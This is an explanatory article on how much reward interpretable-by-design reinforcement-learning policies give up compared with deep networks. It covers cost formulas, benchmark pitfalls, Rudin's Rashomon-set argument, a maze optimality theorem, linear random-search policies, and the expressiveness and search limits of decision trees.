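# What interpretable-by-design policies cost in reinforcement-learning performance

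## Transparent policies and how their cost is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Its best-known results, in Atari games and simulated robotics, come from agents that decide with a deep neural network, which has several layers and thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. These networks score well, but people can't read the reasons for a decision from the numbers. Some researchers therefore build agents whose way of choosing people can read, at least in part, from a heat map of the screen, stored examples, named concepts, a tree of yes/no questions or a short program. The decision rule of such an agent is a transparent policy, usually called "interpretable by design". Researchers can in principle measure how much reward an agent gives up to be readable, provided they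 agree on what to compare.

### States, actions and returns

CartPole is the usual first example. *Cart Pole*, the task's manual page in Gymnasium, a free library of practice environments, describes a pole hinged on top of a cart that runs along a frictionless track. At each step the agent receives the state, four numbers giving the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent then takes an action, pushing the cart left or right, and earns a reward of +1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so it cannot exceed 500.

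A policy is the rule that turns the state into an action. In CartPole, "push towards the side the pole leans to" is a weak policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as learning a policy that maximises the expected return. CartPole starts every episode from slightly different random values, so a high return in one episode may be luck. Researchers therefore estimate the expected return by averaging over many episodes, commonly 100.

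An unconstrained policy network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and the last layer produces a score for each action. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) controlled simulated robots with a network of two hidden layers of 64 units each, which is small by current standards. A network of the same shape for CartPole, a task with four inputs and two possible actions, would have 4,610 adjustable numbers.

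The training method in that paper, proximal policy optimization (PPO), runs the current policy for a while and estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. It then uses the same batch of play several times to adjust the weights so that the better actions become more likely. To keep the policy from changing too much at once, PPO removes the incentive for further change once an action has become, say, 20 per cent more or less likely than it was. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead estimates, for every action, the return that will follow if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the method moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus a slightly discounted version of the highest estimate for the next state. The agent's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

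### Five transparent designs

The designs below are ordered roughly by how much of the path from observation to action a person can read, from least to most.

An attention bottleneck is a layer that lets the agent act only on a weighted summary of a few image regions. A heat map of the weights, drawn over the screen, shows where the agent's information came from but not what the network does with it.

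A prototype policy stores example states and chooses actions based on how similar the current state is to each one. A person can see from the closest example which past situation the agent is using as a precedent, although a neural network usually computes the similarity.

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, and the policy chooses its action using only these quantities. A reader can therefore list everything the decision depended on. A neural network normally still computes the concepts from pixels, and sometimes a network also computes the action from the concepts.

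A decision tree applies a chain of yes/no tests to the state (such as "is the pole's angle above 0.02?") and ends in a leaf that specifies an action. A reader can follow every step if they understand what the numbers in the state mean. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) trimmed a CartPole tree to six leaves without losing performance.

A programmatic policy is source code, written in a small purpose-built language or a general one such as Python. It can do what a decision tree does with nested if-statements, and it can also use arithmetic, loops and memory. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete example for MountainCar, a task where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The program computes three weighted sums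 of the car's position and velocity, one per action, and picks the action with the largest sum. The sum for pushing left is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575. The large negative weight on velocity means that a car already rolling left gets pushed further left, so a reader can see how the rocking builds up.

This order concerns how much of a policy is open to inspection, not how easy the policy is to follow: a thousand-line program can be fully visible and still be hard to understand. Some designs also combine transparent and opaque parts. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) uses readable rules such as "go to surface if oxygen is low" to choose among skills in a submarine game, and leaves the execution of each skill to a neural network. Hierarchical policies of this general kind are the largest group in Saulières's table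 of directly learned interpretable policies, with 20 of the 54 works, though only 12 of the 20 focus on interpretability.

### Trained directly, copied, or explained afterwards

A transparent policy can be trained directly on the reward, as in those 54 works, or produced by distillation, in which a simple policy learns to copy the actions of a trained network, the teacher. Saulières lists about 35 works that build an interpretable copy, and in half of them the copy is a decision tree.

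A tree that copies a network can lower the return only if it replaces the network and plays the game itself. If the network keeps playing and the tree only describes it, the return is unaffected, but the description may be wrong in exactly the states that matter. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) uses trees and regression formulas in this second way, to describe Atari agents that are deep networks.

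Explanations added after training also include heat maps drawn from an ordinary network and verbal justifications. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the source of much of this vocabulary, distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers what else can be learned from the model. Lipton grants that an explanation can be useful without showing how the model works. Post-hoc methods leave the policy unchanged, so they do not reduce its performance. Their weakness is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the action.

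### Two formulas

Raw returns do not compare across tasks. On the Atari game Breakout a random player averages 1.7 points and a professional human 30.5. On Seaquest the figures are 68.4 and 42,054.7, according to the reference list in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). A gap of three points is a tenth of the human range in Breakout and nothing at all in Seaquest. Atari researchers get round this by rescaling:

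human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 and the human reference 100. This scale places an agent relative to people, which is not quite what a study of transparency needs. For that purpose the network takes the human's place:

performance cost = (network − transparent) / (network − random)

The performance cost is one minus a normalized score in which the network's score replaces the usual human score. A cost of 0 means that the transparent policy matches the network, a cost of 1 (or 100%) means that it plays no better than chance, and a negative cost means that it beats the network. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) similarly replaces the human score with that of a DQN variant, and *ANO* (2026) uses the score of a trained expert network for simulated robots.

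In an invented game, random play scores 200, the human reference 1,200, an unconstrained network 5,200 and a decision tree 2,700. The tree's human-normalised score is 100 × (2,700 − 200) / (1,200 − 200) = 250. Its performance cost is (5,200 − 2,700) / (5,200 − 200) = 0.5. A paper could truthfully describe this tree as far better than a human, even though it achieves only half of the network's gain over random play.

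Subtracting the random score matters because a plain ratio of returns can make a worse policy look better. In the Pendulum task, every return is zero or negative. Ringer and Tokic report −207 for their distilled tree and −174 for its teacher, so the tree did worse, but its return is 119% of the teacher's.

Both formulas are affected by flaws in their reference scores. *The Arcade Learning Environment*, the 2012 paper that introduced the Atari benchmark, cautioned that using human scores raises its own issues. There is also more than one set of human reference scores in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), for example, uses a separate name, "Expert HNS", for scores measured against professional game testers. The performance cost uses the network as its reference instead of a human, so it means little where the network barely beats random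 play, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Some papers don't normalise scores and instead report whether a policy "solves" the task. For CartPole, the threshold is 500 in one version of Gymnasium's documentation and 475 in another, while Kohler and colleagues use 490. Ringer and Tokic's distilled CartPole tree averaged 488, which meets only the 475 threshold.

### The test beds

Four families of task supply most of the evidence. The state sizes below come from Kohler and colleagues, except for the last row.

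| Test bed | What the agent observes | Numbers in one state |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control | a few physical quantities | MountainCar 2, CartPole 4, LunarLander 8, BipedalWalker 24 |
| MuJoCo robots | positions and speeds of body parts | Swimmer 8, Hopper 11, HalfCheetah 17, Walker2d 17 |
| Atari from object lists | positions and properties of objects on the screen | Pong 20, Seaquest 180, Space Invaders 188, Breakout 452 |
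| Atari from pixels | the image frames of the game | tens of thousands of pixel values |

MuJoCo is a physics simulator whose robots need continuous actions. A HalfCheetah policy sets six values at every step, while a CartPole policy makes one binary choice. The two Atari rows cover the same games, but in the object-list version an object extractor has already converted each frame into a list, which reduces Pong to 20 numbers. Trees and programs nearly always use such lists because a reader learns nothing from a test on a single pixel.

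Kohler and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict, from a task's features, how simple its good policies would be. The number of state dimensions was the most important feature, whether they measured simplicity by the time needed to compute an action or by the size of the policy. It accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance on the first measure and 36% on the second.

### What a fair comparison needs

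A measured performance cost is only as reliable as the two returns it is calculated from, and the first requirement is that both policies receive the same inputs. If a tree reads object lists while the network reads pixels, the gap between their returns mixes the effect of the design with the effect of the input. Emunds and colleagues avoid this by training every method, including the baselines, on object lists. They supply the lists ready-made, and note that training on objects rather than images may affect performance. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of the design well, but it doesn't measure how much performance would be lost with an imperfect object extractor.

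The methods being compared should also have the same training budget. Emunds and colleagues allow each method 200 million frames on Atari and a billion on Crafter, a survival game. For a distilled policy, the budget should include training the teacher. Even with equal budgets, the result can depend on when performance is measured. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two older algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games by average reward over all of training, but only 19 by average reward over the last 100 episodes, where ACER, one of the older algorithms, won 28.

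The network should also perform well, with its settings tuned. On seven robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random play is 0 and the best result is 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with its clipping parameter at 0.2 and 0.70 with it at 0.3. Comparing a transparent policy with the badly tuned version would make its cost look considerably smaller than it is. A weak teacher causes a related problem in distillation. On LunarLander, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 and its teacher 149, a negative cost by the formula. But Kohler and colleagues count LunarLander as solved at 200, so this teacher had not solved the task, and a better one might well have reversed the result. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher may have been overfitted.

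Finally, the same method trained with a different random seed yields a different policy, sometimes a much worse one. A single run of each method therefore cannot show whether a lower score comes from the interpretable design or from bad luck. Emunds and colleagues average over six seeds and show the spread. Kohler and colleagues report 95% intervals. They also rerun the best policy of each class on 100 new episodes, because the top scorer among many candidates ranks first partly by luck.

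### Simulatability

A loss in performance is justified only if it makes the policy more interpretable, and researchers measure interpretability much less well than performance. The notion they use most often is simulatability. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation "in reasonable time". He points out that this can refer either to the time it takes to read the whole model or to the work needed for a single prediction.

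A network uses every weight in every decision, whereas a decision tree uses only a fraction of its questions. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 questions, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but any one decision passes through only ten of them. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, and that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network. He was writing about models that classify data and set reinforcement learning aside, but his argument applies directly to reinforcement-learning policies.

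Kohler and colleagues measured both senses of simulatability without human subjects. They used the time a policy takes to compute an action as a proxy for the work of tracing one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. They first rewrote every policy as plain Python with each operation spelled out, because optimised library code makes large and small policies of the same class look alike. Trees scored as more interpretable than networks on computing time, but on size, networks could score better than trees with a similar number of parameters. Which design is more interpretable can therefore depend on which sense of simulatability is meant.

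Tests with people vary too. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no specific protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas an earlier study measured how far people's estimates fell from the true value. In research on language models, such as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), simulatability has a different meaning: how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. This measures the quality of the explanation, so even a quite unreadable model can have explanations that score highly.

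Counting a policy's parts also doesn't show whether those parts mean anything to a reader. *ReShap* (2026) prints formulas that approximate the decisions of trained game agents. Its LunarLander formula is a weighted sum of eight quantities, including the lander's coordinates, velocities and tilt. Its formulas for the Atari game Road Runner contain terms such as x13, which a reader can't relate to the game without a key. Ringer and Tokic, who use the number of leaves as their measure, concede that a larger tree with clearly understandable attributes could be easier to read than a smaller one, and that only user studies can show which measures track human understanding.

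Part of the difficulty of measuring interpretability may be permanent. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), interpretability is domain-specific and so cannot have an all-purpose definition. An engineer verifying a controller, for example, needs to read different things than a doctor checking one recommendation. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the first workshop on the subject, included among its open questions how to define and measure a policy's interpretability without user studies. Any laboratory can reproduce a policy's return, but most papers measure its readability by counting leaves, rules or lines, and these counts cannot be converted into one another.

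## The case that transparency need not cost performance

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects as a myth many researchers' assumption that a model people can read must give up some accuracy. The paper covers models that make predictions from data, such as whether a borrower will default, not agents that act. She and her colleagues have since given the claim a mathematical basis and proved a version of it for one reinforcement-learning task.

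### A trade-off assumed more often than shown

Rudin argues that the trade-off is not inevitable, though she does not deny that it sometimes occurs. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, or tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. She reports that when such data is well prepared, deep networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. As an example of belief in the trade-off without evidence, she cites a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubts that a performance gap between a tree algorithm from 1984 and a deep network from 2018 could fairly be blamed on interpretability.

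Rudin's best-known counterexample is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it is weak evidence that simple rules can match the best available neural network. Her broader finding that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict re-arrest about equally well is stronger evidence.

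She also argues that readability can raise accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found mistakes in the records and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark with fixed data can't measure this kind of gain.

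### Rashomon sets

The theory behind the claim starts with the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this effect undermines Breiman's belief that accurate models generally have to be complex.

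Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f that satisfies

training loss of f ≤ training loss of the best model + θ

where the loss measures error and θ is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong in 10% of cases and θ is one percentage point, every model that is wrong in 11% of cases or fewer belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models under consideration that belong.

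The argument starts with finite, noisy data, which leave many models nearly tied in accuracy. If the set of tied models is large, it contains neighbourhoods of similar models. Simple models, such as small trees, often lie scattered among the complex ones, so a wide enough neighbourhood will contain a simple model. Every model in the set is accurate by definition, so that simple model is accurate too.

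Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a collection of 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best. A random sample of 526 is then enough to give a 99% chance that its best model performs close to the best of all 100,000. If only 0.1% are nearly as good, the sample must contain 5,156. They admit that the example is artificial, because nobody chooses a simple class of models at random. Their main theorem instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a small distance, and that models close to each other have similar losses. They concede that most conditions of this kind are hard to check in practice.

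The first assumption is harder to meet when a model has many inputs. A decision tree with an action value in each leaf divides the input space into N pieces and is constant on each. According to an approximation result that Semenova and colleagues cite, such a function can approximate a smooth function of d inputs to within an error proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 2^d times as many pieces, which is 4 times as many for MountainCar's two inputs and about a million times as many for the 20 numbers in Pong's object list. The formula is only an upper limit on the error, so a tree for Pong might need far fewer pieces, but the theory gives little assurance that it will.

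*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, recommends an easier test for a large Rashomon set, which is to run several very different algorithms on the same data. If they score about the same, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for.

Rudin now limits the argument to noisy problems, where the same input can lead to different outcomes. In her account, noise makes complex models do worse on new data, which leads people to use simpler classes of model. In these simpler classes, she argues, a larger share of the models are about equally good. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not noisy, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly into either category. A simulated robot responds to the same push in the same way each time, but the agent learns from noisy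 estimates of how good each push was.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, claim to be the first to extend the effect to agents. They trained several networks to copy one optimal policy, then used formal verification to confirm that some of them behaved identically while relying on different features of the state. However, all the policies were neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show that a readable policy could match their behavior.

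### A theorem about mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that a transparent policy loses no performance on one family of tasks. Their maze is a d-dimensional grid with a goal and k box-shaped obstacles whose sides run parallel to the axes. The agent knows its coordinates and receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so an optimal policy takes a shortest path. The transparent policy is a decision tree in which each question may test a weighted sum of the coordinates. They show that there is always an optimal tree whose depth, or longest chain of questions, is of order log k + 2^d. In two or three dimensions the second term is a small constant, and squaring the number of obstacles only roughly doubles the depth.

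The proof is easiest to follow in two dimensions. It starts by extending the sides of every obstacle into lines across the grid and drawing two more lines through the goal. These lines divide the plane into rectangular cells, each either entirely free of obstacles or entirely blocked. A maze usually has several shortest paths, and Mansour and colleagues prove that at least one of them leaves each cell at a corner. Moving a path's exit point to a corner adds no steps, because on a grid, going right and then up takes as many steps as going up and then right.

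Only the corners now matter, and there are at most about 4k² of them. A standard shortest-path algorithm calculates the distance from each corner to the goal. The tree locates the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones. It then compares the cell's corners, at most four, and sends the agent toward the one with the shortest total route. As in the Rashomon argument, but without the noise, many policies tie for best, so a designer can pick one with a simple structure.

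With 100 obstacles there can be 201 lines in each direction. Finding the cell takes about eight questions per direction and choosing the corner takes up to three more, so choosing any move takes about 19 questions at most. But the lines can create about 40,000 cells, and the tree needs a branch for each free one. By Lipton's distinction, a person could easily trace one decision but could not read the whole policy. The distances stored in the tree also come from a separate calculation, so a reader can check that the agent chose the shortest route but can't see from the tree why a corner is, say, 14 steps from the goal.

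The result depends on several assumptions. The algorithm receives the full map, so it plans a route instead of learning one by trial and error. The obstacles must be boxes. Moves may fail, but only with the same probability α everywhere. Each step then takes 1/(1 − α) attempts on average, which lengthens every path in the same proportion and leaves the best one unchanged. This reasoning fails if moves are more likely to fail in one area than elsewhere. The number of dimensions, d, must also be small, since the term 2^d exceeds a million at d = 20. Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of noise and tasks beyond mazes as open problems. They acknowledge that nobody has found an interpretable policy for Go, chess or Atari, and say that how much performance such a policy would lose is unknown.

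### Linear policies found by random search

Earlier experimental support came from researchers who were not trying to make policies readable. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) looked for the simplest method that could solve the MuJoCo robot tasks. They used linear policies, which, like the MountainCar program, are weighted sums of the state numbers. A linear policy for HalfCheetah has six sums of 17 numbers each, or 102 weights, while a network with two hidden layers of 64 units would have 5,702 adjustable numbers.

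The training method, augmented random search, starts with all weights at zero. It picks a random direction, then runs one episode with the weights changed slightly in that direction and one with the opposite change. After trying many directions, it moves the weights towards the changes that earned more reward. Three additions improve the method: it scales each update by the spread of the returns, rescales the numbers that describe the state so that none dominates, and ignores the least promising directions.

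The table shows average returns over three random seeds alongside those of the best deep method in the same comparison. TRPO is the predecessor of PPO, and SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a reward for keeping the agent's actions varied.

| Task | Simulator steps | Linear policy | Best deep method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | about 120 (TRPO) |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 (SAC) |
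| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 (SAC) |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | about 3,500 (PPO) |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 (SAC) |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 (SAC) |

The linear policies outscored the deep methods on Swimmer and Hopper, but on Walker2d only with the longer training. If random play scores close to zero on HalfCheetah, their performance cost there was large, at about 0.56. The comparison also somewhat favours the linear policies, because Mania and colleagues read the deep methods' scores off published graphs and chose their own settings using the same three seeds that produced the linear scores. Their best result over all settings and seeds was 11,600 on Humanoid, the highest return they knew of in the literature, but only 6,722 on HalfCheetah.

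Mania and colleagues also drew conclusions about the benchmarks. The Humanoid task awards 5 points for every step the robot stays upright, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Earlier researchers had counted the task as solved at 2,500 or 5,280 points, scores that require little or no walking. Mania and colleagues removed this bonus during training, because it led their agents to stand still, and restored it for testing. They then repeated the training with 100 seeds. It succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker2d, so results from three seeds can be very misleading.

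These results show that several standard tasks of 2018 did not need a deep network, so matching a deep network on Hopper is weak evidence about tasks that need more than a weighted sum. A linear policy is also not automatically readable, because few people could predict from 102 weights how HalfCheetah will run.

### Why a constraint might raise the score

Some defenders of transparent models go further and expect them to score higher in some cases. Their reasoning relies on regularisation, the practice of limiting a model so that it can't fit accidents in its training data. A standard bound, which Semenova and colleagues use for a finite class of models with losses between 0 and 1, shows how this works. With probability 1 − ε, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most

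√((ln(number of models) + ln(2/ε)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.08 for a class of 1,000 models and about 0.34 for a class of 10^100. A simple model comes out ahead if it loses less by fitting the training data more loosely than it gains by avoiding accidental patterns. The bound doesn't show that this will happen, since a large class can generalise much better than its worst case. But it does happen: Rudin cites a credit-scoring researcher, Bruce Hoadley, whose point-based scorecard slightly outperformed a network with 2,000 connection weights on test data.

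The same reasoning might explain why the LunarLander tree beat its possibly overfitted teacher, or why an attention agent outscored its unconstrained baselines. But most reinforcement-learning benchmarks test an agent on the task it trained on and change little more than the random starting conditions, so memorising quirks of the game doesn't lower a network's score. If regularisation helps, the benefit should show up mainly in tests on changed environments.

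Shortcuts need a separate argument, because a shortcut can be very simple. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* describes a network that read medical x-rays partly by detecting the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. A decision tree could exploit the same clue with a single question, but a person can see that question and remove it. Limiting the inputs offers stronger protection, because a policy that receives only a list of approved quantities can't use a clue that its designers left out, unless those quantities indirectly reveal it.

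### A policy that exists may still be hard to find

The main objection is that a good simple policy may exist without any training method finding it. In the random-search experiments, the method solved Humanoid after about 143,000 episodes when it rescaled the state, but never solved it without rescaling. Rescaling mostly changes how the search moves among policies and hardly changes which policies are possible. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) reports training linear policies by a similar search, but from demonstrations instead of rewards. The method did well on several MuJoCo tasks but did not become competitive on Ant or Humanoid within a reasonable training time, even though Mania and colleagues had already found high-scoring linear policies for earlier versions of both tasks.

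Rudin accepts that accurate interpretable models "may be hard to find through optimization", but argues that a failed search is evidence about the search method, not the class of models. CART, the 1984 tree algorithm, chooses one question at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. According to Rudin, Breiman wrongly took its mediocre accuracy as a limit of decision trees in general. Newer algorithms minimise the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, and can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin considers the extra computing and expert time worth spending to avoid a flawed model.

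This answer is convincing for tables of labelled examples but weaker for agents. The new tree algorithms need a fixed dataset with a correct answer in every row, but an agent's actions determine which states it meets, and one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where it makes more mistakes. Distillation supplies the missing labels by recording what a teacher does, but a tree that agrees with the teacher in 99% of states can still fail in the few that decide the game. Rudin's answer also makes her claim hard to refute, since no number of failed searches can prove that a good simple policy doesn't exist. A proof that every tree below a certain size must lose some return would settle the question for a given task, but Mansour and colleagues list even the matching lower bound for mazes as an open problem.

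The maze theorem also assumes that the agent receives exact coordinates. If it saw an image instead, every pixel would count as a dimension and the obstacles would no longer be boxes. For images, Rudin points to classifiers built on prototypes, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow, rather than defending small trees. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* reports that these prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, though harder to train.

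## The case that the cost is real, or is paid somewhere other than the score

Many researchers who build transparent policies expect them to lose some performance. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) write that developers in critical settings often prefer a simpler algorithm "although at the cost of performance". In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) concede that their driving programs perform worse than deep networks. On this view, readable policies can express less and are harder to find, and both problems get worse as tasks grow.

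A related objection is that a transparent policy may match an opaque one's score only because people gave it labels, features or a teacher, and the return doesn't measure that help. No single author makes this case in full, but parts of it appear in surveys and in the caveats of papers that propose transparent methods.

### What a small tree can express

Sometimes the right action depends on which of two numbers is larger. Pong contains a choice much like this, because the paddle should move up if the ball is higher and down if the ball is lower. On a graph of the ball's height against the paddle's height, a diagonal line separates the two actions. An ordinary decision tree can't draw that line because each of its questions tests only one number, so every boundary runs parallel to an axis.

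The tree can approximate the diagonal with a staircase by cutting the square into k columns of equal width, then cutting each column horizontally where the diagonal crosses its middle. Each column has two leaves, one per action, so the tree has 2k leaves. It picks the wrong action in two small triangles per column, between the horizontal cut and the diagonal. The two short sides of each triangle are 1/(2k) long, so its area is 1/(8k²), and all 2k triangles together cover 1/(4k) of the square. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 columns, or 50 leaves. A tree that can test weighted sums makes no errors with one slanted split and two leaves.

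Each additional input that affects the choice increases the difference. If the agent must compare a third number with the average of the first two, the columns become k² square towers, and the same method needs 578 leaves for an error of 1%. Comparing a fourth number with the average of three others takes 5,488 leaves, while the slanted split still needs two. With d inputs, halving the error multiplies the number of leaves by about 2^(d−1). But d counts only the inputs that the agent must weigh against each other, so a state of 180 numbers needs no more leaves than a state of two if the right action depends on only two of them.

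This growth is slightly slower than the 2^d in the approximation result that Semenova and colleagues cite, because a tree that stores only actions needs fine detail only near the boundary, while one that stores the value of each action needs it everywhere. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, blame the attempt to represent these values accurately for the excessive size of earlier trees. Their method adds to the tree only when the estimated gain in the whole policy's reward is large enough. Its settings let the designer adjust the trade-off between a smaller tree and a higher reward.

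Errors on 1% of the square don't necessarily reduce the return by 1%. They lie close to the boundary, where the two actions are often almost equally good. But an agent that has to keep something balanced, as in CartPole, may spend much of its time near a boundary. Dispoto and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where buying or not buying makes little difference most of the time, but a few large price changes determine the profit. A simple policy that can imitate only part of its teacher's behavior should therefore imitate it at those moments.

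They also derive a limit on how much return a copy can lose. Here γ (gamma) is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

return of copy − return of teacher ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³)

where A measures how much better or worse the copy's actions are than the teacher's, averaged over the states the teacher visits, and D is the largest disagreement between their action probabilities in any state. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the formula multiplies D² by 495,000. The guarantee is therefore empty unless D is below about 0.014, and a tree that firmly chooses a different action from its teacher in even one state far exceeds that. Such a tree may still do well, but this bound can't guarantee it.

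Slanted splits avoid the staircase but are somewhat harder to read. In Pong the split has a clear meaning, the ball's height minus the paddle's, but a split that combined all of LunarLander's inputs would be much harder to understand. Alternatively, a person can work out that the height difference matters and give it to the tree as an extra input. The tree then needs only one ordinary split, and the return doesn't fall because a person has done the difficult part.

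### Searching without gradients

Gradient descent trains a network by changing each weight slightly in the direction that calculus shows should improve the result. Most choices in a tree or program can't be adjusted this way. For example, there is no intermediate step between a question about the pole's angle and one about the cart's velocity. Verma and colleagues report that the reward can also vary irregularly between similar programs, which makes small edits an unreliable way to search for a better one.

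Trying every candidate is rarely possible either. With ten thresholds for each of CartPole's four numbers, there are 40 possible tests for each branching point in a tree. A tree that applies three tests before each action contains seven tests and eight leaves, so it can be filled in 40^7 × 2^8, or about 42 trillion, ways. A tree one level deeper can be filled in about 7 × 10^28 ways. Many of these trees behave identically, but a search still needs a way to skip the duplicates.

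In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) compare learning a readable policy to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification. They describe program synthesis as NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The journal version (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) instead says that the number of candidate solutions grows exponentially with the size of the solution.

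NP-hardness alone doesn't put trees and programs at a disadvantage to neural networks. It concerns the worst case, and computer scientists have known since 1988 that training even a three-node network is also NP-hard. Networks usually train well anyway because gradient descent tends to find good weights. The argument from search therefore depends on whether trees and programs have an equally good search method.

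In their survey, Glanois and colleagues observe that most work that directly learns fully readable policies covers only "small toy problems", and that the conflict between finding a good policy and keeping it readable gets worse as problems grow. One method they describe limited its formulas to a total of six operators, constants and variables because the number of possible combinations grew too large. Other methods replace yes/no tests with gradual ones so that policies can be trained using gradients, but Glanois and colleagues still consider scaling an open problem.

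*In Search of Trees* (2024) presents an exact search method that finds an optimal tree, provided that the system is deterministic, the starting states are given and each test uses one of a fixed set of thresholds. The method has to be able to run the system but doesn't need a formula for how it behaves. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even for a fixed table of labelled examples.

### From pixels to objects

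Visual games make both problems worse. An Atari frame is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the ball can appear in thousands of places. A tree that tests one pixel at a time needs a separate branch for each place, and more branches under each to locate the paddle. With just 1,000 ball positions and 100 paddle positions, the tree must cover 100,000 combinations to express a rule that compares two heights. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small filters across the whole frame, so it doesn't need to learn separately what a ball looks like in each place.

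No known short rule over raw pixels plays a wide range of visual games as well as a deep network. A program that calls ready-made image-processing functions might get further, but those functions would do much of the object recognition. Verma and colleagues tested their method only on inputs such as a car's speed and position, and left images to future work. According to Glanois and colleagues, few if any deep reinforcement-learning methods that take high-dimensional inputs are readable throughout.

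Designers therefore usually rely on an object extractor. Glanois and colleagues warn that policies built on hand-designed symbols adapt poorly to new tasks and to noisy real environments. If the extractor loses track of the ball, even a perfect decision tree will act on the wrong numbers.

### Costs outside the return

The table lists what a transparent policy may have needed beyond ordinary training, and how a study can account for it.

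| Cost | How to enter it in a comparison |
|---|---|
| Concept labels | Report how many and where they came from; let the network train on them too |
| Object extractor | Report the work of building it; test with its real errors; give the network the same object lists |
| Teacher network | Add its training frames and computation to the transparent policy's total |
| Human pruning | Report the hours and the return before and after; test on episodes the person hasn't seen |
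| Reward shaping | Train both policies on the shaped reward; score both on the original one |
| Purpose-built language | Report what the language already contains; try it unchanged on new tasks |
| Search computation | Count every run, including failures and discarded settings |

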